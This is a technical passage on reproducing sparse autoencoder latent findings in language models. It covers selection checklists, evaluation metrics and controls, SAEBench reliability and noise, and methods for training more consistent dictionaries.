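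Some researchers find latents by searching descriptions that a language model has written. The result of a rule such as "use every latent whose explanation mentions legal citations" depends on who wrote the explanations. One model might describe a latent as "legal citations" and another might call the same latent "numbers after abbreviated titles", so a search for "citation" would find it only with the first model's explanations. Neuronpedia, for example, shows two differently worded explanations for one GPT-2 latent.

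A new SAE also comes without explanations. To repeat a selection that relied on them, a second team would have to explain every latent in the new SAE with the same model, prompt and method of choosing example texts. The team can't do this if the model was a commercial one that its provider has withdrawn. Saving the original explanations lets others check the old selection, but it doesn't help with a new SAE. It is safer to use explanations only to suggest candidates while developing the procedure, and to base the final rule on a score computed on fixed texts.

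Human judgement raises the same difficulty. In Beattie and colleagues' study, a co-author who is an expert on the butterflies examined the five most selective latents for each of three pairs of subspecies. Between 60% and 100% of them matched known traits. Readers can recompute the ranking from the formula and the species labels, but another expert might judge a borderline latent differently. Readers can at least check each decision against the published images and annotations. They can also use these to find mistakes in the contrast data. For example, the image that ranked highest for latent 104 in one species was a mislabelled member of the other.

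### A checklist for judging a procedure

A procedure is executable if someone who has never spoken to its author can run it on a new SAE and get one definite answer. The following questions can reveal gaps before anyone spends computing time on it:

1. Can a reader download or regenerate the exact positive and negative texts, and do the two groups have similar lengths?
2. Does the text alone determine which tokens to use, and does the rule cover special tokens?
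3. Is there a complete formula from the activity on individual tokens to a latent's score, including the threshold for "active" and the treatment of equal values?
4. For an effect score, does the procedure give the baseline, the positions and any division by the size of the removed vector?
5. Does every filter have a numerical limit and a place in the order of steps, and do these limits account for the published number of latents?
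6. Does the rule for how many latents to keep still make sense for a wider SAE, or for one that divides the concept among several latents?
7. Does the procedure fix the sign, and can a latent with the wrong sign pass?
8. Did the author choose the latents, layer and cut-off without using the test texts?
9. If a language model or a person makes any of the decisions, can a reader obtain the model version, the prompt or instructions, and the recorded answers?
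10. Does the code return the published latents from the original SAE, and the same latents under their new numbers after a shuffle?

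## Choosing metrics and controls for re-derived latents

A selection procedure that ranks latents always puts one first, even in an SAE that has no latent for the concept, so the top latent needs a separate evaluation. Suppose a second team runs the citation procedure on its own SAE and gets latent 11,902. To claim that it reproduced the result, the team needs to test the latent on passages that weren't used to select it, with a metric the latent could fail. The right metric depends on what the original team claimed.

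### Which measurement supports which claim

| Claim | Measurement | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent detects citations. | Detection score, such as AUROC, on test texts | Whether the model uses it |
| The model uses it to complete citations. | Change in the output after removing the latent's contribution (ablation) | Whether the damage is limited to citations |
| Changing it changes behaviour. | Change in the output after adding a multiple of the decoder vector (steering) | Whether the model ever does this by itself |
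| The dictionary represents the layer well. | Explained variance | Whether any particular latent means anything |

A high detection score doesn't show that a latent is active mainly on citations. SAE A's citation latent from the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.87 and is active on 78% of passages with a citation and 4% of those without. If the same rates hold in ordinary text and one passage in 1,000 contains a citation, then in 100,000 passages the latent would be active on 78 with a citation and about 4,000 without. Fewer than 2% of the passages that activate it would contain a citation. Claims about what the latent responds to in ordinary text therefore need to be tested on ordinary text.

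For ablation, let y be the correct next token. The average harm from removing latent i's contribution is

A_i = E[log p(y | h) − log p(y | h − z_i d_i)].

The team needs this number for both citations and other text. If it is 0.5 for both, the latent matters to the model but not especially for citations. A value near zero is also hard to interpret, because another latent may carry the same information.

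Steering tests whether replacing h with h + α·d_i changes the behaviour in the expected way. The result depends on α. If the latent's activity never exceeds 8 on real text, steering with an α of 80 tests activations the model doesn't normally produce. Adding random vectors of the same length in place of α·d_i shows how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone.

Explained variance describes the whole dictionary:

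EV = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for no improvement on always guessing the average activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this metric reveals about the latents, using artificial activations of length 100 built from 3,200 known directions. A direction counted as recovered if a latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all the directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE, which applies its limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 directions. An ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

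### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench is a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs. Most of them score many latents or many concepts at once, so a good result supports a claim about the SAE and not about its citation latent. David Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, includes a simple check of what each test depends on. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and shuffled its decoder vectors, so that every latent kept its activity but added the wrong vector. He also built a random SAE with the same average number of active latents. The scores below come from a reduced version of the tests, except that TPP and SCR have their usual setting of ten latents:

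| Test | What it measures | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that can use only five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | The same, with a larger set of tasks and a better-tuned classifier | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | How well a language model predicts a latent's activity from a description | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
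| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class more than others | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents for a misleading property corrects a biased classifier | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact about a thing, such as a city's country, and leaves others alone | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

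The first three tests can't detect the shuffle because they use only the encoder. Steering uses the decoder vector, so a team that wants to steer a model with latent 11,902 can't rely on them. The other three do detect it, but Chanin advises against using TPP and SCR at all. When he set them to remove 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAE trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even with the usual ten latents. TPP scores with ten latents barely correlated with how well the SAEs' decoder vectors matched the known features. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the six.

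### Equal scores, different latents

Two SAEs can do equally well on such tests and still have different latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by varying the amount of training data. They trained four types of SAE (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on three language models (Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B), using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

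SAEBench measured reconstruction by how well the model still predicted text when the SAE's output replaced the model's original activations. This score changed little after early training. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. The other SAEBench results followed no common pattern. Sparse probing scores changed little overall, and autointerp scores were sometimes higher with less data.

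Ghosh and colleagues then matched each smaller-budget SAE on Gemma 2 2B to its reference. They counted shared latents by Paulo and Belrose's rule, and also reported how many latents had the same partner in both matchings, whatever the cosines:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
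| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Agreement on a latent's partner is a weak criterion for a match. In one example, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, a latent for medical topics was paired with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. In another, with an average above 0.8, both latents were active on comparatives such as "more" followed by "than".

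A BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens can reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference SAE while sharing fewer than a third of its latents. A team that has matched a published SAE's benchmark scores therefore still has to look for the citation latent in its own SAE.

It is less clear how much of the remaining difference comes from the data. Even SAEs trained on identical data share only some of their latents, so the 28.9% needs to be compared with the agreement between two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds. The SAEs in this experiment may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three published examples, a latent and its partner have the same index (2782 in one example and 1507 in the other), which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. If the SAEs did start from the same weights, one with a new seed might share even fewer latents.

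Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of training steps constant, but also that they used each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the smaller budgets meant fewer steps, the rise from 2.2% to 28.9% reflects longer training as well as more data.

The choice of training data also affected the scores. Choosing activations that were as far apart as possible gave higher autointerp scores in 79% of comparisons with random samples of the same size, but worse reconstruction. A team could therefore raise its autointerp score by changing the training data and conclude that its SAE was better, even though the SAE had become less faithful to the model.

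They also prove that, as the data grow, SAEs trained on a random part of the data and on all of it converge to the same dictionary, apart from the order of the latents. But the proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one dictionary achieves it. When several dictionaries are equally good, more data alone can't make the latents match.

### A finding that doesn't depend on particular latents

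A claim about what happens when someone removes whichever latent the procedure selects can hold even if every SAE supplies a different latent. *PhysSAE* makes such a claim about neural networks that solve differential equations. The researchers trained three networks for each of six equations, then three SAEs with 512 latents on each network. Matched latents from SAEs on the same network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Just 1–2% of latents had a match above 0.7, so published indices or decoder vectors would be of little use here.

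The selection procedure starts from a physical quantity computed without the network, such as the steepness of the solution, and picks the latent whose activity correlates most strongly with it over space and time. The researchers then removed the latent's contribution and measured the smallest share of the domain that contained 80% of the resulting change. For the heat equation this was 17%, compared with 70% for principal components. The averages over all six equations were 32% and 59%. The researchers report that the effect stayed about as concentrated across networks, although the latents differed between SAEs.

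A claim in this form could be checked with any new SAE, but the experiment doesn't yet establish it. The removals used only the first of each network's three SAEs, so they did not test whether the effect is stable when the SAE changes. The text gives a spread across networks of less than 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads in the results table range from 0.11 to 0.33. The measure also describes how concentrated an effect is but not where it is, so two latents that affect opposite ends of the domain can have the same score.

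Furthermore, the SAE reads the last hidden layer, and the output u is a linear function of that layer. Removing latent k therefore changes the output by

Δu = z_k · (W_out d_k),

where W_out is the matrix of output weights. The factor in brackets is the same everywhere, so the change is concentrated wherever the latent is active, whatever its decoder vector is. An SAE with sparse activity will tend to do well on this measure, and a dictionary that allowed negative activities came close, with an average of 34%. A stronger test would select a latent from each of the three SAEs and compare the maps of where the output changed.

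### Controls

Each control answers a different objection to a good score:

| Control | Objection it tests |
|---|---|
| Random latents that are active equally often | Any latent this active would have a similar effect. |
| Random dictionary | The best of thousands of arbitrary directions would do as well. |
| Untrained language model | The result reflects the text and not what the model learned. |
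| Simple baseline without an SAE | The SAE adds nothing. |

Control latents need to fire about as often as the target latent, because frequently active latents have more opportunities to change the output. They should also have a similar average activity, since that determines how large a vector the ablation removes. To test latent 11,902, the citation latent, the team could remove 99 such controls one at a time and rank all 100 latents by how much removing each one harms citations. If the latents were interchangeable, the citation latent would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of causing the most harm. The same counting argument gives p ≤ 1/(k + 1) for k fine-tuning runs.

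A few latents can dominate the mean effect in comparisons with random latents. When Chen and colleagues perturbed the latents that fine-tuning had added to their graph, the mean effect was 12 times that of matched random latents, but the median effect was only 3.5 times as large. Reporting both the mean and the median lets readers see whether the mean is typical of the latents tested.

In *PhysSAE*, the matched control undermines part of the result. The researchers compared each selected latent with ten random latents of similar average activity. They defined the difference in scores so that a negative value means the selected latent has the more concentrated effect. The published averages are positive for four of the six equations, which favours the random latents, but in the discussion the researchers interpret these positive values as an advantage for the selected ones. A team can prevent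 this confusion by publishing both raw scores as well as their difference.

Running the same search on a random dictionary shows how well it can score without trained directions. In Chanin's experiment, sparse probing scored 0.744 with the random SAE and 0.858 with the trained one. Guessing would score 0.5, so random directions achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. If the citation procedure finds a latent with an AUROC of 0.80, the team should compare that score with the best one the same procedure finds in a random SAE.

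Korznikov and colleagues used controls that leave only part of the SAE untrained. In one they froze the decoder at random directions, in another they froze the encoder, and in a third they let each decoder vector move no further than a cosine of 0.8, or about 37 degrees, from its random start. Everything else trained normally. For BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, the means and standard deviations over three seeds were:

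| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed close to its initial values also had an average autointerp score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

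But their summary that the controls "match" trained SAEs goes too far. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three seeds each, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of equality. The controls are also less random than their names suggest, because at least half of each SAE was trainable. When both halves were random, Chanin's RAVEL score dropped from 0.697 to 0.291. A team that reports a "random SAE" control therefore needs to state which parts it trained.

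For the untrained-model control, the team trains an SAE on a copy of the language model with random weights and repeats the whole procedure. Even random weights give different tokens different activations, so a latent for the string "U.S." could appear without the model having learned anything about law. Heap, Lawson and colleagues made this comparison and gave the result in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found high detection scores in a randomised GPT-2. A good description score alone is therefore not evidence that the model learned the concept. This control matters most for claims about learning, and less for someone who only wants a working detector.

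The simplest baseline for citations is a search pattern for a number, an abbreviated title and another number. A stronger one is logistic regression on the model's activations, trained on the selection texts. Chanin cites earlier work where logistic regression outperformed classifiers based on SAE latents, and other work where prompting and the difference between average activations steered models better than SAEs did. Losing to such a baseline refutes the claim that the SAE is a good way to find citations. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim that the SAE has a citation latent, but readers still need the baseline result to judge whether the latent is useful.

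### Noise in the benchmark itself

A score can change even if the SAE doesn't, because many tests sample texts, train classifiers or ask a language model for judgements. Chanin ran SAEBench five times with different evaluation seeds on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents:

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
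| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, success in changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column applies to two SAEs evaluated once each. If scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives 2.78·√2·s, or about 3.93s. A TPP score of 0.15 against 0.09 could therefore be noise. Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s for three evaluations and 1.5s for five, although his text gives 1.6s and 1.0s.

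A second team that trains its own SAE introduces variation that repeated evaluation of one SAE doesn't capture. To measure this variation, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants more clearly than chance would. On nine metrics, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed. A team comparing two versions of its training method therefore needs to train several SAEs with each version.

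### Stating a tolerance in advance

Before training new SAEs, the team should write down what result would count as a success. For the citation procedure the rule might be:

1. Train five SAEs with new seeds and run the procedure once on each.
2. An SAE passes if the selected latent has an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the test texts and beats the best latent of a random SAE by at least 0.10.
3. The finding holds if at least four of the five SAEs pass.

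The 0.85 threshold should depend on the claim being tested. A latent used to filter legal documents may need a higher score than one used only to show that a citation detector exists. Pilot runs can help set a realistic threshold, but the SAEs from those runs can't then count among the five.

Suppose the results, which are invented, are as follows:

| SAE seed | AUROC of the selected latent | Best latent in a random SAE | Result |
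|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.66 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.68 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.65 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | Fail |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.66 | Pass |

The mean AUROC is 0.86, and four of five SAEs pass, so the finding holds by the stated rule. Reporting only the mean would mislead readers, because four SAEs scored higher and one scored far lower, only 0.05 above its random control. A second team will more likely get about 0.90 than 0.86 from its own SAE, with some risk of a latent that barely works.

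The seed 4 SAE accounts for nearly all of the variation in the scores. Without it, the standard deviation would be 0.01 instead of 0.08. Readers can't see this from the standard deviation alone, and publishing all five scores takes no more space than summarising them.

Seed 4's low score is probably not due to the choice of test texts, because with 500 texts of each kind, the sampling error of an AUROC in this range is only 0.01 to 0.02. This SAE may divide citations between two latents, as SAE B did, and the procedure may have kept only one. The team can check this by testing the two latents together. If they reach 0.87, that is worth reporting as an explanation found afterwards, but the result under the original rule is still 0.72. Dropping seed 4 or replacing it with a sixth seed would hide the failure that the next team most needs to know about.

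Four passes out of five are also limited evidence about future SAEs. By the same binomial calculation as for reappearing latents, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the pass rate is 0.34, and five out of five would raise it only to 0.55. The team can report that the procedure worked in four of five SAEs, but not that it works in 80% of all SAEs trained this way.

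## Publishing something more stable than a single latent

In the invented citation test, the SAE with seed 4 failed, perhaps because it had split citations between two latents. To make its finding hold despite such differences, a team can state the finding about something other than a single latent, or train SAEs that differ less from run to run.

There are three main alternatives to a single latent:

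| Object | What to release | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Group of latents | The selection procedure, the indices it returned, the rule for combining activities, and the SAE | What each member does |
| Subspace | A set of basis vectors, the model and site, and the rule that fixed the number of dimensions | The separate parts, and any threshold for "active" |
| Direction from labelled examples | The vector and offset, the labelled texts, the token positions, the model and site, and any training settings | The chance to discover concepts that nobody labelled |

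### A group of latents

A selection procedure can return a group G, such as one latent for federal courts and another for state courts. The group counts as active if any member is, and it adds the following vector to the reconstruction:

c_G(h) = Σ_(i∈G) z_i d_i

This sum can be the same in two SAEs even if none of their latents match. In the earlier example of two SAEs fitted to one plane, all four latents were orphans, yet both pairs summed to exactly the same activations. A second team can therefore compare the two groups' sums on the same tokens instead of pairing individual latents.

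*Beyond SAEs* gives an example from CLIP, a model that processes images and text. A latent for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072 latents corresponded to six latents in a dictionary of 12,288, which represented features such as fur, tails and puppies. Their decoder similarities to the original latent were only 0.65 to 0.75, so a threshold of 0.7 would count some of them as matches and miss others. A claim about the whole group would not depend on that threshold.

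The researchers also clustered entire CLIP dictionaries by decoder direction and compared the cluster centres across seeds. On their scale, 1 means the clusterings from two seeds agree as well as two clusterings of the same dictionary. Their training method, described below, scored 1 with about 192 latents per cluster and 0.88 with about three. The gap between it and the other methods widened as the clusters got smaller.

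Larger groups of latents match more easily across SAEs, but the match is less informative. If a group contains every latent, its contribution is the whole reconstruction apart from the offset, and any two accurate SAEs will match on that. The team should therefore keep the group as small as its claim allows and compare it with random groups of the same size.

### The subspace that the latents span

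The subspace of a group contains every vector that sums of multiples of its decoder vectors can produce. Two SAEs can choose different vectors within the same subspace, as the unstable latents of GPT-2 seem to do. Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are:

1. Convert each group's decoder vectors into an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular vectors of length one that spans the same subspace. Make these the columns of Q_A and Q_B.
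2. Calculate M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B, which contains the inner product of every basis vector in A with every one in B.
3. Find the singular values of M, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM. They are the cosines of the principal angles.

For example, suppose SAE A has the decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and SAE B has (0.6, −0.8, 0) and (−0.768, −0.576, 0.28). Both pairs are already orthonormal, so the inner products are:

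| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | −0.768 |
| A2 | −0.8 | −0.576 |

MᵀM is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.9216, so the singular values of M are 1 and 0.96, and the principal angles are 0 and 16 degrees. The two planes nearly coincide, although the highest cosine between a latent in A and one in B is 0.6.

Any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share a line, so the angle of 0 here is not evidence of agreement. Chance also matters in larger spaces, where two random r-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of r/n. With r = 2 and n = 768 this is 0.003, so a close match is strong evidence of agreement. With r = 450 it is 0.59, and at least 450 + 450 − 768 = 132 of the angles are exactly zero.

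The unstable latents of GPT-2 fill roughly 450 dimensions, so principal angles alone would reveal little about them. Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of main directions is more informative because it accounts for where the vectors concentrate within their subspace. A subspace of a few dimensions for one concept is more useful to publish than one this broad.

A two-dimensional subspace in Gemma 2 2B takes 4,608 numbers to publish. Another team's basis for the same subspace may contain completely different numbers, so readers need to compare the angles between the subspaces or the matrices QQᵀ, which don't depend on the choice of basis.

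A subspace has no threshold or sign. Almost every activation has some component in it, so a team that wants a citation detector also needs a rule for deciding when an activation counts as a detection. Replacing h with h − QQᵀh removes the whole component, including anything else the model represents along those directions.

### A direction from labelled examples

For a known concept, a team can skip the SAE and calculate a direction from the model's activations. The simplest method is the difference of means:

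w = E[h | citation] − E[h | no citation]

A linear probe instead learns w and an offset b from the labelled examples. The most common kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability that the text contains a citation as 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

The two methods can give very different directions. Suppose the averages differ by (3, 1), and that within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. If the activations are normally distributed and the coordinates are independent, the best linear probe divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.33, 1). Its cosine with (3, 1) is 0.6. The probe gives the first coordinate less weight because it is noisier. For steering, however, (3, 1) is the change that takes the average activation for text without a citation to the average for text with one. Readers therefore need to know which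 method produced the vector and what the team used it for.

The difference of means involves no random starting weights, so the same texts and model give the same vector apart from rounding. New texts change it by an amount that depends on their number. Let D be the length of the true difference, V the total variance within each group and m the number of texts per group. Two teams with separate samples will get vectors with a cosine of roughly

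D² / (D² + 2V/m).

If V is 50 times D², this is 0.17 with 20 texts per group, 0.83 with 500 and 0.98 with 5,000. The two teams can therefore bring their directions as close together as they like by using more text, provided that they sample from the same kind of text. Longer SAE training isn't guaranteed to make every latent stable, since the share of unstable latents on GPT-2 levelled off above zero.

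Probing the raw activations instead of SAE latents may lose little accuracy. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* cites a large study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which probes on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over strong baselines on the raw activations.

The team gives up discovery, because someone has to think of a concept before labelling it. An SAE can still suggest the concept. For example, a team could notice citations because of latent 4,217, label passages with and without them, and publish the resulting direction. That direction will reflect every systematic difference between the two sets, so the passages without citations need to be matched as carefully as the negative texts in a selection procedure.

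### Pooling latents from several SAEs

A team that needs a whole dictionary can build one from the latents that several SAEs have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Train several SAEs with different seeds.
2. Go through their latents one by one, and add a latent to the pool only if its decoder vector has a cosine below 0.7 with every vector already there.
3. Estimate how often each pooled latent reappears among the original SAEs.
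4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappear most often, and train it on about 2 million more tokens.

The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents. Pooling more SAEs lowered the unstable share, with most of the benefit coming from a modest number. On SAEBench, the score for probing with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and autointerp from 0.818 to 0.850, while SCR fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and TPP from 0.107 to 0.090. Judging by the noise Chanin measured on a different SAE, only the autointerp change is clearly larger than chance would produce.

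The drawback is the additional training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that one run with a better training objective could do the same. A stricter test of reproducibility would be to build two pools from separate sets of SAEs and match them.

The experiment also supports the view that unstable latents matter little. An SAE that started from the latents that reappeared least often explained less variance than one that started from random weights and trained for equally long. Removing unstable latents from an ordinary SAE had also done little damage, so a team might conclude that it can discard them.

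There are two reasons for caution. First, every latent chosen for one pooled SAE had a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, but the final training lowered it for some of them. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction. Second, averages over ordinary text hide rare concepts. Suppose a citation latent is active on ten tokens per million, and removing it raises the model's loss by 3 on each of them. The average loss then rises by 0.00003, too little to notice.

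Rare latents also tend to reappear less often, so a rule that keeps the most reproducible ones is likely to discard rare concepts first. A team that publishes a pooled SAE should test it on the rare concepts its readers care about. If the team already knows which concept it wants to study, it can avoid the problem by computing a direction from labelled examples.

### Training SAEs that vary less

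Other methods change the training itself. An ordered SAE removes the freedom to shuffle latents. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train the SAE to reconstruct each activation from its first latent, its first two, its first three and so on. Let ĥ_ℓ be the reconstruction from the first ℓ latents and p(ℓ) the weight given to that length. The loss is

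Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) · E‖h − ĥ_ℓ‖².

Suppose 90% of activations are (4, 0), the rest are (0, 4), and the SAE has one latent for each. With both latents, either order gives a perfect reconstruction. With only the first latent, the average squared error is 1.6 if the latent for the common activation comes first and 14.4 if the latent for the rare one does, so training favours putting the common one first.

Wang and colleagues matched the latents of two SAEs and measured agreement in order by the rank correlation between their positions. For SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the correlation reached almost 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed blocks. But a rank correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of about 750 positions, so a reader can't find a latent by looking up its old index. The average decoder similarity was also lower than for the Matryoshka SAEs.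 Only the early latents were more consistent, which makes the method more useful for common features than for rare ones.

Weight regularisation adds the squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss, so among solutions that reconstruct equally well, those with smaller weights have a lower loss. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Regularisation raised the share of non-collapsed latents with a strict match across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

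However, about 90% of the latents collapsed. In the SAE with 40 active latents per token, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the percentage increase means that the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective width, but did not compare the result with an ordinary SAE of that width.

They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. This counts only latents with a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the regularised SAE had none. If steering with those 115 had always failed, the rate would be 8.0%.

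### Calculating the activities separately for each input

*Beyond SAEs* attributes part of the variation to the encoder, which must estimate all the activities in one step. Suppose two latents have the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same vectors without offsets. On the activation (5, 0), the activities are 5 and 3, and the reconstruction is (6.8, 2.4). The second latent is active only because its vector resembles the first latent's. Training then adjusts both decoder vectors to correct the encoder's error.

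The method in the paper, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each activation it searches for the nonnegative activities a that minimise

½‖h − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ Σ_i a_i.

With λ = 0.5, the example gives activities of 4.5 and 0. The penalty makes the first activity too small, so ConSDL recalculates the nonzero activities without the penalty and gets 5 and 0. It then updates the decoder. Another penalty discourages latents that are active together from having similar decoder vectors.

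The researchers compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on four small models, two for images and two for text, at three widths and three sparsity levels. ConSDL's average decoder similarity between seeds was 0.84, and the average correlation between the activities of matched latents was 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages of the six baselines. Compared with the best baseline on each measure, the gains are 1.9% and 13.3%, so ConSDL improves on the best alternatives mainly in how closely the activities of matched latents agree.

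With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about ten times as long to train per token as a TopK SAE, and 22 times as long to calculate activities afterwards. These times exclude running the language model. The researchers have not shown that the gains extend to models with billions of parameters. A published ConSDL latent has no encoder row, so its record has to include the whole dictionary, λ and the search settings.

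### Identifiable and archetypal SAEs

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary doesn't guarantee reproducible latent activities. With decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and two active latents allowed, the activation (4, 4) equals both 4·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) and 1·(1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0.8). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that this ambiguity can occur and makes three changes to a TopK SAE to reduce it.

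First, activities can be negative, so the SAE doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions. Second, a penalty discourages overlap between decoder vectors that the SAE is likely to use together. For two vectors with a cosine of c, the penalty is c². Third, the encoder revises its estimate in five steps. The following results are for SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. Each row adds one change, and the last column is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs, divided by the number active in either:

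| SAE | Reconstruction error | Decoder similarity | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activities allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Penalty on overlapping vectors added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On this model, allowing negative activities produced the whole gain in consistency. The penalty reduced consistency here but raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585 on the image model DINOv2. The five-step encoder gave nearly perfect agreement on the simpler of two synthetic datasets, but on Pythia it made the SAE slightly less consistent than the TopK baseline. The researchers attribute this to training difficulties, since the same SAE had the best reconstruction. For a team working with language models, allowing negative activities without the other two changes looks most promising.

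Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced for image models in 2025, require every decoder vector to be an average of reference points, so fewer dictionaries are possible. The method's reported consistency is already in doubt because of the identical starting points that Brzozowski and Chung found. It may also not suit language models. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text activations, and *Beyond SAEs* left it out of its comparison after training proved unreliable.

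### Agreement without accuracy

Dictionaries can be perfectly consistent and still useless. If every team took its decoder vectors from the same published list of random numbers, the dictionaries would all match without describing the language model. A method that restricts training can cause a milder form of this problem by pushing every run towards the same mistake.

Choosing between SAE methods by consistency can favor the less accurate one. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, where the true directions are known, ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.572 with each other but only 0.479 with the true directions, so they shared some of their errors. Matryoshka SAEs with fixed blocks were less similar to each other (0.538) but closer to the true directions (0.502).

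Duplicate latents can also raise the score. When *Beyond SAEs* removed the penalty on similar latents, decoder similarity on Pythia-160M rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but 3,191 of the 12,288 latents were near-copies of others.

Consistency is still informative, since agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions across the synthetic tests in the same paper. But those data were built as sums of a few fixed directions, and real activations may not have that structure. A team should therefore also run its evaluation metric on the consistent dictionary and on a control with the same restrictions but random directions.

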